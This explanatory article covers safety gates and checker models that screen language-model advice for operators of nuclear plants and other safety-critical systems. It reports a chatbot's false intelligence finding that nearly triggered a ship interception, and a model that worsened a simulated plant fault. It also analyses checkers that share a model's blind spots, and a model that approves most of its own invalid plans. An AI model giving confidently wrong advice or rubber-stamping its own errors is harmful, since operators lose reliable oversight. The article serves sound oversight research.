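# Safety gates for language-model advice in safety-critical operations, and how operators keep the final decision

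## Language-model advice in control rooms and how it can go wrong

Safety-critical operations are activities in which a single wrong action can kill people or do serious damage, such as running a nuclear reactor, balancing a power grid, directing air traffic or operating a chemical plant. An operator is the trained person who is responsible for such a system and decides what to do when something goes wrong. Since 2023, researchers and companies have been building assistants for operators from large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which answer questions in ordinary prose. A recommendation is an action or diagnosis that an assistant proposes and leaves to a person to act on. A safety gate is a component between the model and the operator that estimates the risk of each recommendation and uses that estimate to determine how it is handled. The operator then makes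 the final decision. It is harder to assess how safe the gate and operator are together than to assess either alone.

### A false intelligence report in 2026

A near miss in US military intelligence in the spring of 2026 shows how people can come close to acting on a model's error. The steps in such work resemble those in a control room: a model interprets data, a person accepts the interpretation, and other people prepare to act on it. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that an intelligence report had circulated through the US military during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

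The identification came from a chatbot, according to CNN's account as related in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). An analyst at US Special Operations Command had queried the chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which made the flawed analysis look like any other intelligence product.

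The military prepared to intercept the ship. According to Menon (2026), in *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China*, two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board it, and two others said that aircraft were already in the air. Officials stopped the operation shortly before it was due to begin, after looking more closely at the underlying intelligence and finding the chatbot's part in it. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, which also retells CNN's story, credits a special operations analyst with the discovery.

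This account rests on four unnamed sources. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii-based command that produced the original intelligence, replied to CNN, and CNN did not identify the AI system. One source called the intelligence "entirely false" and said the episode "almost started a war", but CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so there is no outside confirmation that the intelligence was false. The account is more useful on how the error spread. CNN also reported that the military has no single standard for verifying AI-generated information and that its organisations use different tools and safety procedures. In this case the check came very late, and it worked because someone went back to the source material instead of relying on the finished report.

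### The operator's job and the four stages of automation

In modern plants, automatic controllers hold temperatures, pressures and flows near their targets. The operator sets the targets, watches the instruments, works out what has happened when readings drift, and takes over when the controllers cannot correct the problem. Engineers call this role supervisory control. Difficult situations are rare, but operators often have to handle them under time pressure, with instruments that may disagree. They most want advice in these situations, which is also when it is hardest to check.

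In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens described four stages at which automation can support this work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Suppose the water level in a reactor's steam generator begins to fall. At the first stage, an automated system collects the level, flow and pressure readings on one screen. At the second it infers that a feedwater pump is failing, at the third it proposes starting the standby pump, and at the fourth it starts that pump. A designer can automate any of these stages heavily and leave the others to people.

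An advisory system stops short of the fourth stage, which formally leaves decision authority with the operator. Decision authority is the right and the practical ability to accept, change or refuse a proposed action. The intercept shows why this formal arrangement is not enough. In CNN's account, the chatbot worked only at the first two stages, and nobody is reported to have asked it whether to board the ship. Yet once the cargo was "known", that nearly determined the choice of action. A diagnosis therefore counts as a recommendation, just as a proposed action does.

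### What operators have now

The largest deployment in a safety-critical industry is at the first stage. In August 2026 the Californian company Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, for US nuclear plants. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations helped to develop and validate it, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). Nearly all of the 94 US reactors had an offer to integrate AI into their operations during 2026, and most accepted, according to an October *IEEE Spectrum* report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026).

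NIVA's role in operations is mostly to help staff use documents. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes the two assistants it launched with. The Knowledge Assistant uses regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports to answer plain-language questions. The Operating Experience Assistant searches records of past events by meaning instead of by keyword, and staff can then ask it questions about the results. Both assistants find relevant records with a retrieval model that Atomic Canyon trained on more than 53 million pages of data from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. NEI Magazine notes that the answers carry inline citations that plant staff can check. As described, neither assistant controls equipment or tells an operator what to do with a running reactor.

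A third assistant would move closer to that. EPRI's Robert Austin presented the pilot project to the regulator's AI symposium in March 2026. His slides, *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), list a troubleshooting function that would draw up "AI-assisted plans for degraded components or system conditions". A plan for a degraded component is third-stage support. Austin's schedule put the module in the second quarter of 2026, but at the August launch it was still in development, with a pilot due later in the year. The slides also mark every screenshot as unverified output. The two finished assistants went through a six-month pilot whose early users included Constellation Energy, the operator of 21 reactors, but neither Axios nor World Nuclear News gives an error rate for the assistants' answers.

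Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, does not expect AI to make decisions about plant operation in the short or long term because of the regulation and risk, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *IEEE Spectrum* report. This is reassuring about the third and fourth stages, but an answer that misstates a limit or overlooks a relevant event can still influence a decision made by a person. Lauderdale also told Axios that the industry cannot meet its goals without AI to extend its workforce, which IT之家 describes as skilled but shrinking fast. If experienced staff leave while the assistants spread, fewer people will be able to recognise a wrong answer on sight.

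Researchers have gone further than this with language models in safer settings. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, Lim, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Texas A&M University connected GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to a test loop that imitates a reactor's cooling system. Four electric heaters with a combined maximum power of 15.7 kilowatts take the place of nuclear fuel. The model had no tools to act on the equipment, but it received live readings, the operating limits (80°C for the coolant loops, 200°C for the heaters) and forecasts from a digital twin, a computer simulation of the equipment.

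In the test that Lim and colleagues print in full, the loop was idle and the user wanted 1.89 kilowatts of electrical output, a figure the researchers calculate from the heat because the loop generates no electricity. The model advised moving the simulated control rod from fully inserted to about 65.91%, which would raise the heating power to roughly 5.33 kilowatts while keeping temperatures within their limits. Lim and colleagues write that it gave stepwise guidance, with 5% increments, 30-second holds and a pause at 80% rod position, but the printed answer advises only a gradual adjustment and contains none of those figures. They also report that the model flagged impossible readings, such as negative flow rates, when they injected them. The study is evidence that a model can turn live readings into operating advice, but it reports no trial with operators and does not show how often the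 advice is right or what people would do with it.

Heating and cooling buildings is less dangerous and has a larger literature. In *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies published between 2023 and March 2026. They assessed how realistic each study's evidence was and where the boundary of responsibility lay between the language model and physical decisions about the building. Four studies reached pilot level and none reported sustained use. They classed no study as ready for industry to adopt, three as near-term and 63 as research-only, and they place autonomous operation by AI agents at the research stage. The studies include a system that issued temperature setpoints in a real office, which is fourth-stage automation, but a poor choice there mainly affects comfort.

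Neubauer and colleagues favour trials of narrower roles under human supervision, such as answering operators' questions from manuals and explaining the output of conventional controllers. Their ratings reflect how researchers have tested these systems more than what the newest models can do. A very capable model would probably still rate as research-only if its developers had tested it only in simulation.

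### Why a fluent answer can be false

A language model writes its answer one small piece of text at a time. At each step it computes how probable each possible next piece is, given the prompt and its answer so far, and selects one of the likely ones. Training fits these probabilities to patterns in a vast body of text, and later training rewards answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Both make true statements more likely on the whole, but neither guarantees that a particular sentence matches the state of a particular pump. The same process produces true and false sentences, with the same grammar and layout and often the same confident tone. Hesitation in a colleague's voice is a useful warning that a model's prose may lack. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes are not necessarily easier to spot.

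The answer from the Texas test loop copies its input figures accurately, but its diagnosis is muddled. The digital twin forecast the state that the loop would reach after a power increase, and the answer compares the idle loop with that forecast as if the loop should already have been at power. It describes temperatures as "significantly lower than expected" and attributes this to "insufficient heat generation". An operator who believed this might look for a fault in the heaters when nobody had turned them up. Lim and colleagues read the answer more favourably, as a correct finding that the inserted control rod explained the zero output and that the equipment was sound. The answer mentions the rod's position, but it never rules out an equipment fault.

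A model can also reason correctly from bad input. The target of 5.33 kilowatts came from the digital twin, which had overestimated the heating power by 6.6%; the true figure was 5 kilowatts. The twin also underestimated electrical output by 42%, giving 1,096 watts when the true value was 1,889. The model did not receive that estimate, so nothing in its input showed that the forecast contradicted the user's demand.

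A model that tests well on one class of equipment may also be unreliable on another. Neubauer and colleagues describe a study in which additional training raised a model's accuracy at diagnosing faults in air-handling units from 29.5% to nearly 100% on a standard benchmark. The model also worked on air-handling units that were new to it, but chillers and other classes of equipment each needed separate training. In another study, the recommendations varied between runs. An operator cannot detect either problem from a single well-written answer. Citations like NIVA's help with some of these errors if the search found the right record and the reader opens it.

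### The safety gate and its mistakes

A safety gate is meant to warn the operator when the wording of the advice does not. It compares its estimate of risk with one or more thresholds to choose among three decisions. It can pass a recommendation, so that the operator sees it normally. It can ask, which means showing the recommendation with a required check, such as reading a second instrument before going on. Or it can withhold the recommendation. Researchers have built a prototype of this kind for a simulated nuclear control room.

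The gate can err by passing a wrong recommendation, called a gate miss, or by questioning or withholding a correct one, called a false stop. With the same risk estimates, a stricter threshold gives fewer misses and more false stops. A false stop may delay the right action in an emergency, and operators who see false stops every day may start to click through the checks.

Operators also make errors of their own when they use automated advice. A commission error is following advice that is wrong, as the analyst did who turned the chatbot's finding into a report and as, in effect, did the people who prepared the boarding. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated aid did not point it out. For example, an engineer might ask an assistant about earlier failures of a valve and conclude that there were none because the search missed the record. Both errors can stem from automation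 bias, the tendency to give automated advice more weight than the other evidence warrants or to accept it without checking. Defense One (2026) reported that researchers at Wharton call a form of this bias "cognitive surrender".

A gate can intercept a wrong recommendation, but it has nothing to intercept when the model fails to mention a problem. It can also cause an omission error by withholding a correct warning from an operator who has come to rely on the assistant for warnings.

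Multiplying a gate's miss rate by the rate at which operators followed wrong advice in a test can underestimate the number of wrong actions, because operators may follow the errors that pass the gate more often. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and the gate withholds 45 of the 50 and passes 5. If operators in an earlier test acted on 20% of the wrong recommendations they received, the expected number of wrong actions is 50 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 1. However, a gate is likely to catch the errors that look odd and miss the plausible ones, and operators who know that a gate has screened the advice have less reason to check it. If they follow the remaining wrong recommendations 80% of the time, the expected number of wrong actions is four, even though the gate still withholds 45 of the 50 errors.

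## How a Bayesian safety gate works in a simulated nuclear control room

The prototype gate for a nuclear control room is part of NuHF-Claw, an assistant that guides operators through procedures, described in *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing and their colleagues developed the assistant on a simulator of a Chinese high-temperature gas-cooled reactor. The gate uses the human error probability, the estimated chance that an operator fails at a given task under given conditions. Specialists in human reliability analysis, a branch of safety engineering, normally calculate this in advance as part of a plant's risk assessment. Xiao and colleagues want software to recalculate it while the operator is working, and to restrict the assistant when the probability is high.

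### From plant data to a path through the screens

The simulator sends 33 readings, such as thermal power and the speed of the helium blowers, to a neural network that processes them in time order and classifies the event that started the disturbance. In the case study, it identified a lost connection between the generator and a 6-kilovolt busbar, one of the conductors that distribute power inside the plant. Xiao, Tong and colleagues reported in *AutoGraph* (2025) that a classifier of the same design scored 100% on data from seven simulated scenarios. Seven scenarios cover only a small part of what can go wrong in a plant, and such a classifier ordinarily has to choose among the events in its training data. The later steps all depend on its choice, so after a wrong diagnosis the software would retrieve the wrong procedure and estimate how well the operator would carry it out.

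NuHF-Claw uses AutoGraph, an earlier system by the same group, to work out how an operator would carry out a procedure on screen. A one-line instruction in a digital control room can require several actions. To check whether a certain pressure reads 13.86 megapascals, for example, the operator opens the flowchart menu, chooses the nuclear island (the part of the plant around the reactor), opens one of its screens and finds the reading there. AutoGraph stores these routes in a graph. Each node is a button, screen or reading with its name and position, and each link shows which item contains which. The researchers built the graph by hand from recorded clicks, and it covers some of the simulator's panels. The software can then translate an instruction into a list of clicks and flag instructions that need many clicks. One screen sequence in the NuHF-Claw case study takes 11 interactions.

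Some evidence from real plants suggests that the screens deserve this attention. In *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms*, Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2026) analysed 59 formally reported events at Chinese nuclear plants between 2021 and 2025. They found interface deficiencies in 42.6% of the events, and the odds of a departure from the procedure were 2.35 times as high when the interface was involved. The sample is small and excludes slips that operators corrected before they had to be reported, so it shows an association but not how much improving the screens would help.

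The graph also limits the language model to suggesting steps that match something on the interface, which should stop it from inventing a button. It does much less to stop a wrong action, because the graph also contains valid routes to the wrong valve. AutoGraph can also make the clicks itself, and it was faster than the human participants in every scenario its developers compared. An assistant that can do this could move from advising to acting, which is one reason to put a gate in front of it.

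### How long the operator will need

NuHF-Claw next simulates the operator. A language model turns the list of clicks into a program for ACT-R, a computer model of human cognition that imitates how people see, remember and move. ACT-R estimates how long a person would take to find each item, recall the instruction and make the clicks. In the AutoGraph study, ACT-R predicted that checking one reading would take 37.1 seconds.

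Real operators' times vary around such an estimate. Xiao and colleagues describe the variation with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, with most times fairly near the median and a few much longer. They set the shape parameter, which fixes the spread, at 0.28, so the 95th percentile is 1.585 times the median. The value reflects completion times for tasks inside control rooms and comes from the method in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA) (NUREG-2256)*, which Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022) wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

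P_t is the chance that the required time exceeds the time available. If the time available is a fixed number,

P_t = 1 − Φ( ln(time available ÷ median required time) ÷ 0.28 )

where ln is the natural logarithm and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Take an invented task with a median time of 300 seconds. With 480 seconds available, the logarithm of 480 ÷ 300 is 0.47, dividing by 0.28 gives 1.68, and P_t is about 0.047. With 600 seconds available, P_t is about 0.007. Two extra minutes reduce the chance of running out of time by a factor of seven.

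P_t is only as accurate as the time estimates used to calculate it. The time available depends on how quickly the plant's condition worsens, which nobody knows exactly, and the NRC warns that treating it as a fixed number makes P_t too low. In the NRC's example, the median time required is 20 minutes and the median time available is 30 minutes. P_t is 0.0029 when both times follow lognormal distributions and 0.00013, about 22 times lower, when the time available is fixed. Replacing the lognormal distribution for the time available with a Weibull distribution, another common choice, raises P_t to 0.025. Xiao and colleagues do not say where NuHF-Claw gets its time available.

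The spread of 0.28 may also be too narrow. Chang (2024), in *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*, reports that crews differ most on short control-room tasks, such as those under 20 minutes. In one set of experiments, the 95th percentile was up to six times the median. Chang considers a factor of two a reasonable bound for long tasks. These figures probably overstate the relevant spread, because they include crews that made mistakes and recovered, which P_t should exclude. But even a factor of two would raise P_t in the 600-second case from 0.007 to 0.05.

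The NRC also counts required time until the plant reaches the necessary state, and cooling a system down can take far longer than starting the cooldown. A simulation of an operator looking, remembering and clicking covers only the operator's time, so someone has to add the plant's response time separately.

### The chance of a cognitive error

An operator with plenty of time can still miss an alarm, misunderstand the situation or choose the wrong response. The NRC's method gives such errors their own probability, P_c, on the assumption that there is enough time to act. Analysts first decide which functions a task requires: detection, understanding, decision-making, carrying out the action, and coordination between teams. They then estimate the chance that each function fails:

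P_failure = P_base × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …] ÷ R

P_base depends on how familiar the scenario is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. The weights w cover 17 other influences, such as the interface, fatigue and time pressure. An influence with a weight of 3 triples the error rate. R accounts for chances to notice and correct a mistake, and is normally 1. Suppose the base rate for misunderstanding a situation is 0.002, and a poor interface and time pressure each have a weight of 3. The error probability is then 0.002 × (1 + 2 + 2) = 0.01. If a task can fail in several ways, P_c is the probability that at least one of those failures occurs.

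In NuHF-Claw, a language model rates these conditions through a component called KRAIL, which began as a tool for human analysts. In *KRAIL*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2024) used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model first broke a written case down into the task, its context, the mental activities involved and the time constraints. With examples and NRC data in its prompt, it then proposed the type of failure, the influencing factor and other attributes. An expert reviewed the proposal and corrected it where necessary. The base error rate itself came from a database, and the model's ratings, with any corrections, determined which rate the lookup returned.

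The KRAIL researchers tested it on 96 cases they had prepared with help from language models and experts. With five examples in the prompt, the correct influencing factor was among the model's top five answers in 72% to 89% of cases, depending on the kind of factor. Counting the top five answers is reasonable for a tool that gives an expert a shortlist, but a gate running in real time needs one answer, and the description of NuHF-Claw includes no expert who picks it. KRAIL as tested also returned only the base rate, so the weights for the interface and time pressure had to come from elsewhere.

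A single wrong rating can change the result greatly. The KRAIL study reprints NRC estimates, based on expert judgement, of the probability that an operator dismisses critical data while assessing an emergency. The probability is 0.0016 if the operator has not formed an inappropriate bias and 0.25 if the operator has, which is more than 150 times higher. Which estimate applies depends on the operator's state of mind, and clicks and plant readings are weak evidence of that.

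Even the NRC's own analysts, according to Chang, could not confidently choose the right level for some factors with ten levels. In *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, Hildebrandt (2026) warns that a language model may also invent plant details or rate a factor by the everyday meaning of its name instead of the method's criteria, and that fluent prose can hide the missing evidence. Hildebrandt proposes requiring a source or a declared expert judgement for every rating, marking unsupported ratings, and keeping the result a draft until a person has reviewed it. These steps are practical for an analysis in an office but much harder in a control room, where the answer has to arrive within minutes.

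### Combining the estimates

In the NRC's method, the overall human error probability is

P = 1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t)

The operator succeeds only by finishing in time and avoiding a cognitive error, so the formula multiplies the probabilities of both. With P_c = 0.01, the invented task has a total probability of failure of 1 − 0.99 × 0.953 = 0.056 when 480 seconds are available and 0.017 when 600 seconds are. A gate with a threshold of 0.05 would restrict the assistant in the first case but not in the second. The table shows that this separation is fragile.

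| Illustrative case (median 300 s, P_c = 0.01) | P_t | Total | Against a threshold of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480 s available | 0.047 | 0.056 | Above |
| 600 s available | 0.007 | 0.017 | Below |
| 600 s available, 95th percentile at twice the median | 0.050 | 0.059 | Above |
| 600 s available, but the operator waits 150 s for the risk estimate | 0.074 | 0.083 | Above |

The last row reflects the time KRAIL takes to produce an estimate. It averaged about 100 seconds per case, and Xiao and colleagues put its upper limit at 150 seconds. An operator who has to wait 150 seconds before starting has 450 seconds left instead of 600, and that delay pushes the risk over the threshold. Preparing the estimate in advance would avoid the delay, but conditions might have changed by the time it is used. Newer models may be faster than the one in the 2024 tests, and the developers plan to shorten response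 times.

NuHF-Claw replaces the NRC's formula with a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each quantity. An arrow from "operator overloaded" to "cognitive error" means the chance of an error depends on whether the operator is overloaded, and the table gives the chance in each condition. When new evidence arrives, the network uses Bayes' rule to update all the connected probabilities.

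An invented example for the 480-second case shows how a small network differs from a fixed formula. Suppose operators are overloaded 20% of the time in this situation, and overload affects both kinds of failure.

| | Overloaded | Not overloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of running out of time | 0.15 | 0.021 |
| Chance of a cognitive error | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| Chance of failing in either way | 0.18 | 0.026 |

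Averaged over both conditions, P_t is 0.047, P_c is 0.01 and the total is 0.056, the same as before. But if the system detects overload, the total rises to 0.18, and if it rules overload out, the total falls to 0.026, below the threshold. The network can also be used to infer causes from outcomes. If the task has failed, the chance that the operator was overloaded rises from 20% to about 63%.

Xiao and colleagues feed P_t, P_c, the predicted workload, signs of confusion and the severity of the influencing factors into their network, which returns a single "Action Risk Probability". They do not publish the network's probability tables, which would take a lot of data to fill. If all five inputs fed directly into the result, its table would need 32 probabilities with two levels per input and 243 with three. *InSight-R* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2025) shows the structure of a Bayesian network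 the same group used earlier. That network follows the simulator's menus, so the electrical system leads to a screen, and the screen to five readings such as power factor and excitation voltage. Student participants made errors on 12 of its paths, seven of which were relatively slow. This is weak support for treating a long task time as a warning sign, and the errors are far too few to fill a large table.

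### What the gate does with the result

The gate compares the network's output with limits set in advance. If the risk is low, the assistant may help with minor screen navigation. If the risk is high or the operator appears overloaded, the assistant may only make a suggestion and explain the risk, and the operator must approve the suggestion before anything happens. These outcomes correspond roughly to passing and asking. Xiao and colleagues describe no equivalent of withholding, so the suggestion still reaches the operator even at the highest estimated risk.

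The rule preserves the operator's formal authority, but it requires human approval in the situations where the software rates the human as most likely to fail. An overloaded operator must then read a suggestion and a risk explanation on top of the original task. Still, letting the software act alone would be worse if its advice is unreliable, and a forced pause may prevent some hasty actions. Only a trial with operators could show whether approval works as a real check under these conditions.

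NuHF-Claw also models operators one at a time, although they work in crews. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) criticises human reliability analysis in general for this, arguing that every generation of methods has kept to "a single operator, a single error probability". The criticism applies to NuHF-Claw but is somewhat unfair to the NRC's method, which includes coordination between teams and whose lowest error rates assume that colleagues check each other's work. NuHF-Claw's model predicted very different workloads for the three operators in its case study, with overall scores of 55.8, 33.3 and 36.7 out of 100, but it does not represent the less busy operators helping the busiest one or catching that person's mistakes. Xiao and colleagues leave crew behaviour to future work.

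### The evaluation

In the NuHF-Claw case study, graduate students of nuclear science worked through a shutdown procedure on a full-scope simulator. They reduced power to about half, adjusted feedwater and control rods in turn to regulate the steam temperature, checked valves and connected the shutdown loop. A reward for speed put them under time pressure. Each student circled an action on a card before doing it and crossed it off afterwards, and no one skipped a step.

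The number of students is unclear. The description of the experiment lists three, two master's students and one doctoral student, but the discussion of the results refers to six participants. Each session lasted 20 to 40 minutes, and the total was about three hours. Three people would have taken at most two hours, so the total fits six better. The AutoGraph study from the year before had six participants, two master's and four doctoral students, with the same session length, total time and checking card, and a similar reward. However, its participants did different tasks, 29 checks of individual readings in five scenarios. The NuHF-Claw study may have reused some of the earlier data or only the earlier description, but it is not possible to tell which from the published account.

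The participants were not licensed operators in either case. The InSight-R study acknowledges this limit for its students and argues that the method can improve as new data arrive. Even if it can, the current estimates may not hold for licensed crews, who know their screens and procedures far better and are likely to make different errors.

Xiao and colleagues report that the predicted task times closely matched the students' recorded cursor movements and that the predicted workloads agreed with questionnaires. These results concern the simulated operator. For the gate, the researchers publish no values of P_t or P_c, no threshold and no example of a recommendation that it restricted. They write that the experiments show the system can "dynamically constrain unsafe autonomous recommendations", but they report no trial in which the gate was given a wrong recommendation. Its rates of gate misses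 and false stops are therefore unknown.

A worked example in *AutoGraph* allows a rough check of the error estimates. The researchers used the NRC's method to calculate a human error probability of 0.0082 for the reading that was predicted to take 37.1 seconds to check. They had observed two errors on this step. If each of the six students attempted it once, the observed error rate was one in three, about 40 times the estimate. The comparison is biased against the estimate because the researchers chose the step for its errors and tested students in a hurry rather than trained crews. Even so, it gives no reason to think the estimates are accurate enough to use for setting a threshold.

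### The operator's error and the advice's error

A human error probability measures the chance that the operator fails at a task the analyst has already defined as the right one. Even a perfect estimate would therefore leave out a large part of the risk, which is the chance that the task itself is wrong. Suppose the assistant recommends closing a valve that should stay open. The valve is easy to find, the operator has 600 seconds and the estimated error probability is 0.017. The gate treats this as low risk because the operator is very likely to close the valve correctly, and the result is a gate miss. If the assistant correctly recommends a harder action with 480 seconds left, the estimate is 0.056 and the gate requires approval, which is a false stop.

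NuHF-Claw has some protection against bad advice. Its suggestions start from the plant's written procedures, which leaves less room for invention than free-form answers would. The software may also tend to make mistakes in the situations that confuse operators, in which case a high human error probability would sometimes coincide with bad advice. No published test of the gate measures how often this happens. In the example of the wrong diagnosis, the two might not coincide, because the software could retrieve a simple, familiar procedure for a fault that the plant does not have.

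Bad advice can also raise the human error probability. In the NRC data, an inappropriate bias made the error of dismissing evidence far more likely, and a confident wrong diagnosis from an assistant could plausibly create such a bias. A gate that rates the operator's state before the advice appears would not account for this effect.

A designer could add the missing quantity to a Bayesian network as a node for whether the recommendation is correct, with an arrow to the operator's chance of taking a wrong action. The network would need estimates of how often the advice is wrong in the current situation and how often operators follow wrong advice. NuHF-Claw's inputs provide neither estimate.

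## Estimating the probability that a recommendation is wrong

To stop bad advice, a gate needs an estimate of how likely the advice is to be bad. Three probabilities are easy to confuse: that a recommendation is wrong, that following it causes harm, and that the operator makes an error carrying it out. The nuclear prototype estimates only the third.

Some wrong advice is usually harmless, such as starting a standby pump when the main pump is healthy, but other wrong advice makes a fault worse. In *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), language models responded to faults in a simulated chemical plant. In one run, a drum was leaking and the model lowered the drum's target level, so the plant drew more liquid out. The plant shut down after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 minutes when nobody intervened.

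For a recommendation that reaches the operator, the chance of harm from wrong advice is

P(harm) = P(wrong) × P(followed if wrong) × P(harm if wrong and followed)

Multiplying invented values of 2%, 50% and 10% for the three factors gives 0.1%. The second factor depends on the operator. A gate can collect evidence on the other two from the model's stated confidence, repeated answers, a second model, written rules and a simulation of the plant.

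### The model's stated confidence

The method that takes the least computation is to give the model the question and its own answer, and prompt it for the probability that the answer is right. The number it returns is useful as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers rated 90% are right, for example. A common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group the answers into bands of similar confidence and find the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band, and it is zero when calibration is perfect.

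*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) measured how well OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra predicted its own success on 87 open geometry problems. Before attempting each problem, the model estimated its chance of solving it. The estimates averaged 61.7%, but it solved nine problems, or 10.3%, and the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513. A gate that passed everything rated 80% or higher would have passed nine attempts, six of them failures. The model chose the problems itself and kept only those it rated at 50% or more, which favours overestimates. Predicting success at a hard proof is also different from judging a finished piece of advice.

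The estimates still helped to rank the problems. When a solved and an unsolved problem were paired at random, the solved one had the higher estimate about 71% of the time (a figure called the AUROC), compared with 50% for guessing. A plant could use such a ranking to decide which advice to check first, but it would need its own records to turn the scores into probabilities.

Other models are much better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the Brier scores of 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower is better. Guessing among four options and stating 25% each time gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 0.103, about as well as a human volunteer with internet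 access (0.105). Five models did worse than guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

Some of the questions were deliberately obscure, such as one asking for the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book, so the scores may not apply to advice on running a plant. The differences between models are more informative, because they show that an operator cannot assume that 90% confidence means the same thing from two models, or that a new version will be calibrated like the old one.

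A good calibration score can also be useless to a gate. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model has an ECE of zero if it always states its average accuracy as its confidence. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, a model that states 98% confidence in each is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of about 0.02, but its confidence gives the gate no reason to stop one recommendation rather than another.

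### Agreement among repeated answers

Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and use the share of matching answers as the confidence. This catches unstable answers, such as the building-control advice that varied between runs, but not a mistake that the model makes every time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports 12 questions, out of 46 graduate-level science questions, on which GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude models gave the same wrong answer. On those 12, the average agreement among repeated answers was still about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for Claude. The sample is small and the models are old, but the weakness does not depend on the model, since a stuck level sensor, for example, would give every run the same false reading.

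### What a checker's verdict is worth

A second model can act as a checker. It receives the recommendation and the evidence, and accepts or rejects the advice. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 2% are wrong. The checker catches 90% of the wrong ones and also stops 5% of the correct ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a recommendation is wrong once the checker has accepted it, with the vertical bar meaning "given":

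P(wrong | accepted) = P(wrong) × P(accepted | wrong) ÷ [P(wrong) × P(accepted | wrong) + P(correct) × P(accepted | correct)]

= 0.02 × 0.10 ÷ (0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.95) = 0.0021

The checker flags 180 of the 200 wrong recommendations and 490 of the 9,800 correct ones. Only 27% of the 670 flagged recommendations are wrong, because wrong advice is much rarer than correct advice. The checker passes 20 wrong recommendations, or 0.21% of everything it passes.

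Now suppose that the checker shares the assistant's blind spots and catches only half of its errors.

| | Catches 90% of errors | Catches 50% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations flagged | 180 | 100 |
| Correct recommendations flagged | 490 | 490 |
| Share of flags that are justified | 27% | 17% |
| Wrong recommendations passed | 20 | 100 |
| Share of passed recommendations that are wrong | 0.21% | 1.1% |
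| Share of all verdicts that are right | 94.9% | 94.1% |

A checker can let through five times as many errors while its overall accuracy falls by less than one percentage point. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends directly measuring how often a checker accepts the errors that the model it checks actually makes.

A model that checks its own answers can accept most of the wrong ones. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 judged 100 of its own plans for rearranging blocks. It accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans and rejected only one of the 55 valid ones. By Bayes' rule, its approval reduced the chance that a plan was invalid from 45% to 41%. Current models are far stronger, but their approval would be just as uninformative if they accepted wrong answers at a similarly high rate.

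The probability that a recommendation is wrong after passing the check also depends on how often the assistant is wrong before checking. If the assistant's error rate rose from 2% to 10% during an unusual event, 1.2% of the recommendations passed by the better checker would be wrong, even if it still caught 90% of the errors. An estimate based on routine days would be less than a fifth of the true rate.

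### When the adviser and checker make the same mistakes

An additional checker helps only if it catches errors that the others miss. In the example, 20 wrong recommendations pass the better checker. An additional checker that fails independently and catches 90% of them would leave two. One that misses the same 20 would not reduce the errors and could still block more of the correct recommendations.

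Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their mistakes have correlation ρ, then

P(both accept a false claim) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

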